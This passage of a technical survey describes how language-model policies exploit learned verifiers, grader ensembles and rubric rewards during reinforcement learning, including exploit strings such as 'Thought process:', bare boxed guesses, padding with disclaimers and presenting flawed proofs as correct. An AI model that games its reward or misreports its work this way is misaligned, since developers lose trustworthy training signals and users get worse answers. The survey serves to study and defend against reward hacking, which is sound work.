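Without the checks, a single repair blocked more cheating but caused about one in ten honest attempts to fail. Repeated repair was better at blocking cheating and kept most of the honest passes. The same checks would suit a learned verifier, which would be fine-tuned instead of having its code changed, although Zeng and colleagues tested only programs.

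### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

A verifier that criticises proofs can refuse too much in a different way, by inventing faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors, or 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians supplied the correct scores. The verifier's reward was

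$$R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $s'$ is its score, $s$ the experts' score, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the listed problems exist. If a proof is fatally flawed, the verifier gets full reward for scoring it 0, even if it misses the real flaw and makes one up.

To prevent this, they had experts grade the verifier's written analyses and trained a second model on those grades. The second model reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, $R_{\text{meta}}$, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero even when the score was correct.

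The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the second model that supplied part of the reward also measured the quality, so some of the gain could reflect what that model rewards rather than better analysis. New grades from experts would be a better test.

The second model also made it possible to label new proofs automatically. One analysis may miss a subtle flaw, so Shao and colleagues generate many. More analyses also bring more invented faults. Suppose each analysis finds a real flaw 20% of the time and wrongly faults a sound proof 5% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose too that the second model confirms 90% of real faults and 10% of invented ones. With 16 analyses, the chance of at least one reported fault is:

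| | Flawed proof (real fault) | Sound proof (invented fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Any analysis reports a fault | 97% | 56% |
| The second model also confirms it | 96% | 8% |

Their actual procedure runs several checks on each analysis that reports a fault and takes a majority vote on whether to confirm it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks agreed well with experts. However, the arithmetic above assumes independent errors, and a proof would still get a 1 if its only flaws were of a kind the verifier never notices.

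They also used the second model to discourage the proof-writing policy from presenting flawed proofs as correct. The policy has to assess its own proof, and this assessment carries 24% of the reward. If the policy submits a fatally flawed proof and rates it perfect, it gets no reward, but if it accurately reports the flaw, it can still get 0.24.

Expert graders judged that the final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system also used extensive search at test time, so this result doesn't isolate the second model's contribution.

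### What to measure after every retraining

Retraining can create new weaknesses while fixing old ones. The fine-tuned verifier, for example, began accepting "{". Each new version therefore needs another audit that matches the training set-up, including how answers are extracted. In both the audit and the training run, Lyu and colleagues passed the verifier the last boxed answer or, if there was none, the last 1,000 characters.

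Average error is a poor measure of how much a verifier over-rewards answers. In Reddy M and Karmakar's run with real test labels, the average error at each refit had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much the reward model over-rewarded the policy. In another of their tests, rescaling a verifier's scores cut its average error by 30% without changing which answers it ranked highest, but raised its excess reward for the most deceptive answers from 0.52 to 0.76.

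| Measurement | Answers to use | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate for each kind of worthless answer | The earlier list, plus newer exploits kept out of fine-tuning | A high rate for any one kind, even with a low average |
| False rejection rate | The latest policy's right answers, with hard questions counted separately | A rise on short answers, unusual formats or hard questions |
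| Right answers newly refused | A stored set that the previous version accepted | Refusals that share a feature, such as an opening phrase |
| Agreement with people or another trusted check | A few hundred recent answers, labelled without seeing the verdicts | A fall since the previous version |
| Exposure | A new sample from the latest policy | An accepted exploit that has become more common |
| Share of reported faults that are real | Criticisms of both sound and flawed work, graded by experts | Correct scores with invented reasons |

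The developer should also score one fixed set of answers with both the old and new versions of the verifier. If the old version accepts 55% of them and the new one accepts 40%, a drop in training reward after the switch may be due to the stricter verifier rather than a worse policy.

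## Combining several graders and scoring conservatively

Even a retrained verifier has undiscovered weaknesses. Adding graders can protect the reward, because an answer that fools one grader may not fool another. The protection depends mainly on whether the graders make mistakes on the same answers. The rule for combining their scores into one reward usually matters less, although a bad rule can undo the benefit.

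### Three independent graders

Suppose three graders each accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, with independent errors. A majority then accepts 97.2% of right answers, because all three graders accept 72.9% of them (0.9³) and exactly two accept another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The last column of the table assumes that 10% of the policy's answers are right.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Share of rewards that go to right answers |
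|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Any of the three accepts | 99.9% | 27.1% | 0.73 | 29% |
| Majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.94 | 79% |
| Unanimity | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0.73 | 99% |

A majority vote produces fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections than a single grader. Requiring unanimity gives a lower $J$ than using one grader, but it nearly eliminates false acceptances, which matter most on hard questions.

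If all three graders accept any answer that begins with "Thought process:", every rule in the table will accept those answers too. Adding more graders with the same weakness would not change the result.

A shared blind spot can also account for most of the errors that remain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 wrong answers have the opener, and the graders judge the other 950 independently. A single grader accepts about 145 wrong answers, a third of which have the opener. Requiring unanimity reduces that to 51, but 50 of those have the opener. Using the opener is then almost the only way for the policy to earn an undeserved reward.

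If only two of the graders have the blind spot, a majority vote still accepts all 50 answers, while requiring unanimity reduces that to about five. Requiring unanimity therefore helps when at least one grader lacks the blind spot.

### How independent real graders are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often graders fail together. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a departure from the most common human label as an error. He then calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

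$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of graders and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders. The correlation was 0.39, so nine graders are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, three graders are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more graders cannot raise the total above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine graders was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single grader scored 71.8%, and on two further datasets of the same type it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Finding the best grader requires labelled answers, which an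 audit of the verifier already supplies.

Ambiguous items on which the models all chose a defensible minority reading may explain some of this correlation, but they can't explain most of it. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, they were worth 1.99.

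Choosing graders from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

The audit is a better guide to choosing graders than the developer's name, because it records which worthless answers each grader accepts. In tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was weak on AIME and OpenAI o1 on GSM8K. A reward that required both to accept could pass at most 0.4% of the worthless answers on AIME and 4.7% on GSM8K, however correlated their errors were. The most useful figure for choosing a panel is therefore the share of each kind of worthless answer that every member accepts. Average correlation on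 ordinary answers can hide this share, as can $J$.

### Correcting for shared errors

Changing how the graders' votes are weighted recovers little of what a panel loses when its graders' errors are correlated. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each grader's error rates from the votes alone, and another that weights graders by their measured accuracy. The best stable result closed 11% of the gap between the panel and graders that vote independently.

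*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the graders' shared errors directly. It needs no labelled answers and starts from a table of the scores that 11 to 20 graders gave to a set of answers. Some of the correlation between graders' scores is specific to particular graders, and some comes from hidden factors that affect many of them, such as answer length. CARE separates the two by splitting the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into a sparse part, for the correlations between particular graders, and a low-rank part, for the hidden factors. It takes the strongest shared factor to be quality, treats the rest as sources of bias, and weights the graders accordingly.

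CARE usually agreed with human labels better than simpler rules did across 12 benchmarks. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with majority vote on the UltraFeedback dataset. Plain averaging also beat majority vote there, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than averaging's. On a dataset of online advice, one version of CARE was right 54.3% of the time and another 69.5%, compared with 62.6% for majority vote.

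Zhao, Shin and colleagues also tested six of the worthless answers from the earlier audits. CARE cut false acceptance of "Thought process:" from 67.4% under majority voting to zero, and also cut it to zero for one punctuation mark. It still accepted each of the other four between 37% and 50% of the time, which is far too often for a training reward.

CARE was tested only on fixed sets of answers. Its main assumption, that quality is the strongest factor shared by the graders' scores, could fail during training. If the policy has learned a trick that fools most of the graders, the difference between answers with and without the trick may become the strongest shared factor, and CARE would then treat the trick as quality. CARE can use a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor, which would guard against this if the set were kept up to date.

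### From several scores to one reward

Suppose $k$ graders give one answer the scores $g_1, \dots, g_k$, with mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s$. The main ways to combine them are:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar g$ |
| Minimum | $\min_j g_j$ |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | $\bar g - \lambda s$, or $\bar g - \lambda s^2$ |
| Confidence weighting | $\sum_j c_j g_j \big/ \sum_j c_j$ |
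| Dropping disputed answers | $\bar g$ if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\tau$; otherwise the average reward of the undisputed answers in the group |

When graders give yes-or-no verdicts, taking the minimum score is the same as requiring a unanimous yes. With two graders, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean also gives the minimum.

The methods can rank the same answers differently. Suppose three graders give one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and give another 0.6 each.

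| Method | Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 | Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | **0.67** | 0.60 |
| Median | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | **0.60** |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.40 | **0.60** |
| Mean minus half the variance | **0.63** | 0.60 |
| Dropping, with a limit of 0.3 | no effect on training | 0.60 |

The right ranking depends on why one grader gave 0.3. It may have detected a mistake that the others missed, or it may have failed to parse the notation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong, so the evidence leans towards distrusting the answer.

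The penalty has to suit the scale of the scores. When scores lie between 0 and 1, their variance is so small that subtracting half of it hardly changes the result. Taking the minimum has a different problem if one grader scores everything 0.3 lower than the others, because the minimum is then nearly always that grader's score and the other graders have almost no effect.

Confidence weighting gives more weight to graders that are more certain of their ratings. If grader $j$ rates answers from 1 to 5, the developer can often read the probability it gave to each rating and calculate the variance $v_j$. The grader's weight is then $c_j = 1/(1+v_j)$. Suppose one grader gives 90% probability to a rating of 5 and 10% to 4, while another splits evenly between 1 and 5. Their average ratings are 4.9 and 3, their weights are 0.92 and 0.20, and the combined rating is 4.56, compared with a plain average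 of 3.95. The weighting helps if confident graders are usually right, but it makes the combined rating worse if an exploit makes a grader confidently wrong.

GRPO's scaling also changes the effect that a combining rule has on an exploit. In the next table, two graders give yes-or-no verdicts on a group of eight answers. Two of the answers use an exploit that fools only one grader, and both graders judge the other six correctly. In the first three columns of figures, those six are two right answers and four ordinary wrong ones. In the last column, all six are wrong.

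| Method | Advantage of a right answer | Of an ordinary wrong answer | Of the exploit | Of the exploit when no answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.73 |
| Dropping | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |

When an exploit fools one of two graders, averaging their scores halves its reward. But if none of the sampled answers to a question is right, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels that reduction, and the policy learns from the exploit as strongly as if it had fooled both graders. Dropping answers on which the graders disagree prevents this but never discourages the exploit. Of the three methods, only taking the minimum score discourages it, and only when the samples include a right answer.

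### What reward model ensembles achieved

The first careful tests of conservative scoring used scalar reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with five proxy models instead of one. The five models shared training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between human raters.

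Over-optimisation did not appear when the best of up to 12,500 answers was chosen by the graders' minimum score or with a variance penalty, but it did appear with the mean score when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

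Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the preference data. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

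This disagreement made ensembles useful. Ensembles of five reward models reduced exploitation more when the models had different pretraining than when they shared the same pretraining, and both kinds beat a single model. But some exploits received high scores from every member. Summaries came out too short when policies were trained for factuality and too long when they were trained for quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Using the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than using the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

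The studies probably reached different results because they involved different kinds of labelling error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so each model could fit the noise differently and the ensemble could cancel much of it. If human raters consistently favour long summaries, every model trained on their choices learns that preference, and the ensemble can't cancel it.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this. When training with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ reaches its optimum, the policy's probability of giving answer $y$ is proportional to

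$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an undeserved extra reward of 0.5 makes an answer $e^5$, or 148, times as likely as it should be relative to an accurately scored one. If only one of five graders makes that mistake, the mean is too high by 0.1 and the factor is just 2.7. If all five make it, the factor is 148 again. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that a growing ensemble with unbiased errors approaches the policy that the true reward would have produced, while an error common to all members never averages out. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and in their experiments GRPO stayed well below the theoretical limit, so the factors show the direction of the effect better than its size.

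### Two graders for medical and scientific answers

Liu, Harrington and colleagues applied grader ensembles to training with rubrics. Their method, RaRE, uses confidence weighting and drops disputed answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps, with eight answers to each of eight questions per step, and tested it on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. GPT-4o mini graded the test but was also one of the training graders, so they had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade many of the same responses.

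| Training reward | Score from GPT-4o mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence-weighted | 33.0 | – |
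| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence-weighted, disputed answers dropped | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 30.7, well below DeepSeek alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers whose two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale raised the score to 34.7, which is 0.8 points above the best single grader. But with GLM-5.3-Flash as the evaluator, this ensemble scored a point below DeepSeek alone. The full method, with GPT-4o mini in place of Gemini, led by more than two points under both evaluators.

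Runs with slightly different limits cast some doubt on gains of this size. On a 1,000-prompt test of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, the score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. Dropping 14% of the answers might weaken training, but dropping 2% seems unlikely to lower the score by four points. Chance differences between runs are a more likely explanation, and the published confidence intervals for HealthBench don't account for them because they cover only the choice of prompts. With LoRA, the ensemble and two single graders each scored 0.295.

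For science questions, Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained five copies of each policy. The full method dropped about 24% of the answers, and policies trained with it answered 41.2% of a GPQA Diamond test set correctly, against 40.6% for policies trained with the best single grader. They report that the difference is not statistically significant.

Two other ways of using confidence scored below the untrained model's 0.266 on the 1,000-prompt test. Weighting each grader by the probability of its most likely rating gave 0.214, and using only the more confident grader gave 0.198. The version with the variance scored 0.336.

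These experiments show better scores but don't establish resistance to exploitation. No run compared the training reward with a trusted check during training, and 100 steps may be too few for an exploit to develop, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier didn't fail until about step 450. When another model regraded the results, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini alone lost 3.1 points and the full method lost only 0.9, so GPT-4o mini's biases may have inflated the single-grader score. But the policy trained with DeepSeek alone lost only 0.7, so the full method's small loss is weak evidence that the ensemble helped.

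The graders' disagreements seem to have been mostly about strictness. GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers in four later runs that paired it with a newer DeepSeek model. One rubric required a response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's response argued the opposite, yet GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. A rating of 4.99 leaves almost no variance, so confidence weighting alone would have given the mistaken grader nearly full weight.

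Dropping this response kept the policy from learning from the mistake, but the response deserved a penalty, and taking the minimum score would have given it one. Liu, Harrington and colleagues didn't try the minimum or compare RaRE with using the stricter grader's score whenever the two graders disagree. Either would be a natural test, given how one-sided the disagreements were.

### Searching for answers that all graders overrate

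A policy in training in effect searches for answers that score well, and a wider search finds larger errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how this affects an ensemble in a simpler setting, where a generator writes $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If each grader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two graders' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

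$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

With nine graders and Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the standard deviation of the average error is 68% of a single grader's. If the errors were independent, it would be 33%.

If the errors don't have heavy tails, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average, apart from any offset shared by all answers to the question. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, this bound is 0.20 with one grader and eight answers, and 0.25 with nine correlated graders and 1,000 answers, so the wider search outweighs the benefit of eight extra graders. The bound assumes that the graders stay as well calibrated on new answers as on old ones. Afrin and Shihab warn that policy training can break this assumption, so the bound may well be too low for reinforcement learning.

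They also prove that an error the graders share can't be detected from their scores alone. If three graders give an answer 0.9, its true quality could be 0.9, or it could be 0.4 with each grader 0.5 too high. Telling these cases apart requires an outside check or extra assumptions, such as CARE's assumption about the strongest factor. Penalizing disagreement and dropping disputed answers both have this limit, because they act only on errors that graders don't share, which averaging already reduces.

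Their experiment on real graders compared six rules for choosing among 32 answers to maths problems. On 120 test problems, taking the average of five graders selected a right answer 10.0% of the time. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and a weighting based on measured correlations each reached 10.8%, or one more problem. CARE reached 9.2% and the best single grader 7.5%. None of the differences from the average was statistically clear. Using five graders instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average across all possible panels, and clearly reduced how far the scores overstated quality. The answers came from a very small model that solved only 3% of the problems, so the experiment had little power to detect differences between the rules.

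### Graders that measure different things

The rules above assume all the graders judge the same quality. Developers also combine rewards for separate aims, such as correctness and brevity, and the policy can exploit the combination even if each reward works as intended. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths with one reward for a right answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. It reports pass@4, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

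| Reward | pass@4 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of the two | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counted only when the answer is right | 58.1% | 175 |

When the reward was the average of correctness and brevity, the policy learned to write a bare guess in a box, because brevity is easier to achieve than correctness. For example, if a bare guess is right 10% of the time and always brief, while a full solution is right 60% of the time and never brief, the guess earns an average of 0.55 and the solution only 0.30. Li, Woo and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of GRPO with two rewards, that any rule treating the rewards alike ends up favouring the easier one, wherever the policy starts.

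Giving brevity a small weight doesn't reliably fix this. When no answer in a group is right, GRPO's scaling makes even a small brevity reward count in full, as it does with a length penalty. In a harsher test, any negative number earned the extra reward. Qwen3-1.7B eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and smaller weights only delayed this.

The minimum failed for a different reason, since it gives no reward for a correct but long solution. The policy therefore has no incentive to learn to solve a problem at length before it can solve it briefly. Requiring every grader's approval is sensible when three graders all judge correctness, but it can work poorly when they judge different qualities.

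The rule that worked, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes the extra reward conditional on the main one. With correctness $R_P$ and brevity $R_A$ each equal to 0 or 1, the reward is

$$r = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct but long answer scores 0.5, and a correct and short answer scores 1. The policy scored about five points lower on pass@4 than with training on correctness alone, and its responses were 44% shorter. In the test with negative numbers, the policy matched the correctness-only result.

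A developer usually knows which reward is the main one, but Li, Woo and colleagues also describe an automatic test for identifying it. They train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. This was correctness every time, and the other rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far.

These experiments used stored answers or program tests to decide correctness. The gate offers no protection if the main reward comes from a learned verifier that can itself be exploited. For example, if that verifier accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer, the model can get the rewards for both correctness and brevity by outputting only that phrase.

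### What caution costs

Strict rules such as unanimity reject some correct answers, and they reject more with each added grader. If each grader independently accepts 90% of correct answers, unanimity accepts 73% of them with three graders, 59% with five and 39% with nine. The loss is smaller when errors are correlated, because the graders tend to make the same mistakes, but added graders then also catch fewer wrong answers.

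Requiring graders to agree unanimously does the most harm on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi give an example of a verifier that rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest problems. If three independent graders were all like this, unanimity would accept only 13% of those right answers, while a majority would accept 51%. Under unanimity, a group with a single right answer would then usually provide no signal. A developer could require unanimity where the policy often succeeds by luck or trickery and a majority where right answers are scarce, but this gives up protection on the questions where exploits do the most damage. Where a reference answer exists, improving the grader is safer than loosening the rule.

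Dropping disputed answers wastes some of the training data. Liu, Harrington and colleagues stored the dropped answers and tried to learn from them later, but the policies did no better than those trained without them. They also point out that graders may disagree because one correctly detected a safety problem that the other missed, in which case dropping the answer discards that warning.

Conservative scoring may also favour bland answers. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both rank three scores of 0.6 above a mixture of high scores and one low one, so a good but unusual answer loses to one that every grader scores as acceptable. In medicine, that could mean general advice to see a doctor instead of a specific diagnosis. Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum can lower performance because it is conservative, though in their experiments it matched or beat a single reward model.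 The danger is probably greatest for essays and advice, where graders can reasonably disagree about what is good, and smaller for maths problems, where a right answer should satisfy every competent grader.

Extra graders also take computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that reward model ensembles use more memory and computation even when their members are LoRA versions of one model. Graders accessed over the internet can be inexpensive. The two graders in RaRE cost $4.46 for a 100-step run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone, which produced a worse policy. Querying the two graders one after the other increased the time spent on rewards from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds per batch.

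Requiring unanimity can take far fewer verdicts than running every grader on every answer, because the later graders need to check only the answers that the earlier ones accepted. With the three independent graders from the start of this section and a policy that is right 10% of the time, the first grader accepts 18% of the answers and the second accepts half of those. The average answer then needs 1.27 verdicts instead of three, and the reward is the same. The second check goes to accepted answers, where the exploits are, whereas a hybrid verifier rechecks rejected ones.

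## Grading with rubrics when there is no single right answer

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for a question. If it rewards the wrong things, adding graders that use the same rubric doesn't help. A policy can exploit a rubric by getting credit for criteria its answer doesn't meet, which is a verifier error. It can also meet the criteria with an answer that is worse overall, which even a perfect verifier would reward. Gupta and Joshi count both wrong verdicts and badly specified criteria among the errors of rubric rewards.

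### From criteria to a reward

Suppose someone asks what to do about chest pain that has spread to the left arm. A short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | 5 |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause and explains what points to it | 3 |
| Says what to tell the ambulance crew, such as when the pain began | 2 |
| Penalty: suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | 4 |

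The verifier reads the question, the answer and the criteria, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward with

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for a penalty, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds. An answer therefore earns points for meeting the desired criteria and for avoiding the faults.

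If the verifier credits an answer with meeting the first two criteria and finds no advice to wait, the reward is (5 + 3 + 4) / 14, or 0.86. If the answer named a heart attack but didn't explain what pointed to it, it fails the second criterion, and its true score is 9/14, or 0.64. GRPO can magnify this small difference. In a group of eight where every answer's true score is 0.64 and the verifier overrates only this one, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if a yes-or-no verifier had accepted only that answer.

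Some developers subtract penalties from the total, divide by the positive weights alone and raise any negative result to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, discussed below, uses this version, which scores the same example answer 8/10. All the answers in a group share one rubric, so GRPO's scaling cancels the difference between the two formulas, except when a negative result is raised to zero. In that case, an answer that meets no criteria and advises waiting gets the same reward as a blank one, so the penalty has no effect.

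### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They did each training run twice, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak verifier and once with gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. They had chosen these verifiers by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

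The panel also graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out questions per subject every 25 steps, without affecting the reward. From these grades, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,P_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is 1 if the training verifier credits a criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $P_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over every criterion of every question. If the only newly credited criteria have weights of 5 and 3, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/8.

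| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The rate covers only new credits, so 65% doesn't mean most of the reward was undeserved. It can also rise without the verifier becoming easier to fool, because once a policy runs out of criteria it can really satisfy, a larger share of its new credits will come from verifier errors. But scores on HealthBench suggest the weak verifier did harm the policy. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, they peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

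Under the weak medical verifier, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers than the 7-billion-parameter policy but were about as prone to exploit the verifier. Their exploitation rates started at about the same level as the smaller policy's and also rose by about 25 points.

The panel is an imperfect standard. On answers that human experts had labelled, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The strong verifier scored 80, within the range of the panel's members, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been deserved. GPT-4o mini scored about 75.

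Across the four runs, the verifiers gave 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. They fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the chest-pain rubric:

| Verifier's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The answer names a heart attack but doesn't explain why |
| Credits content that the answer never states | 34.6% | The answer calls the pain an emergency, and the verifier infers the advice to call an ambulance |
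| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer describes what ambulance crews do, not what to tell them |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types hardly differed between verifiers or subjects, or during training. The grading prompt for both verifiers already included an instruction to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to fix the most common mistake.

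### Higher scores for worse answers

A better verifier didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the policy trained with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

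| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for this comparison, though sensible for medical advice, may have favored the untrained model, because they asked the panel to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result for a different medical policy. Two graders working without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. For writing tasks, the same two graders almost always preferred the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every field.

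The rubrics themselves probably explain the medical result. In the 500 rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

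The policy never sees the rubric, so it has to guess what the verifier will look for. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the untrained model's prompt, the panel gave it a medical score of 0.75, compared with 0.25 without them. The policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38. Much of the policy's shortfall therefore came from not knowing the criteria, and an answer that mentions thirty relevant things will match more unknown criteria than one that mentions five. If no criterion penalises length, adding another point can raise the score but not lower it.

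Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, answers that satisfied more of the content criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy apparently made more false claims because it made more claims overall. These are correlations, and each set-up had only one training run.

### How a sum hides a missing essential

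*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up their criteria. In the chest-pain example, an answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance scores 9/14, the same as an answer that does everything except that. As with the average of correctness and brevity, the policy can earn the easier points and neglect the ones that matter.

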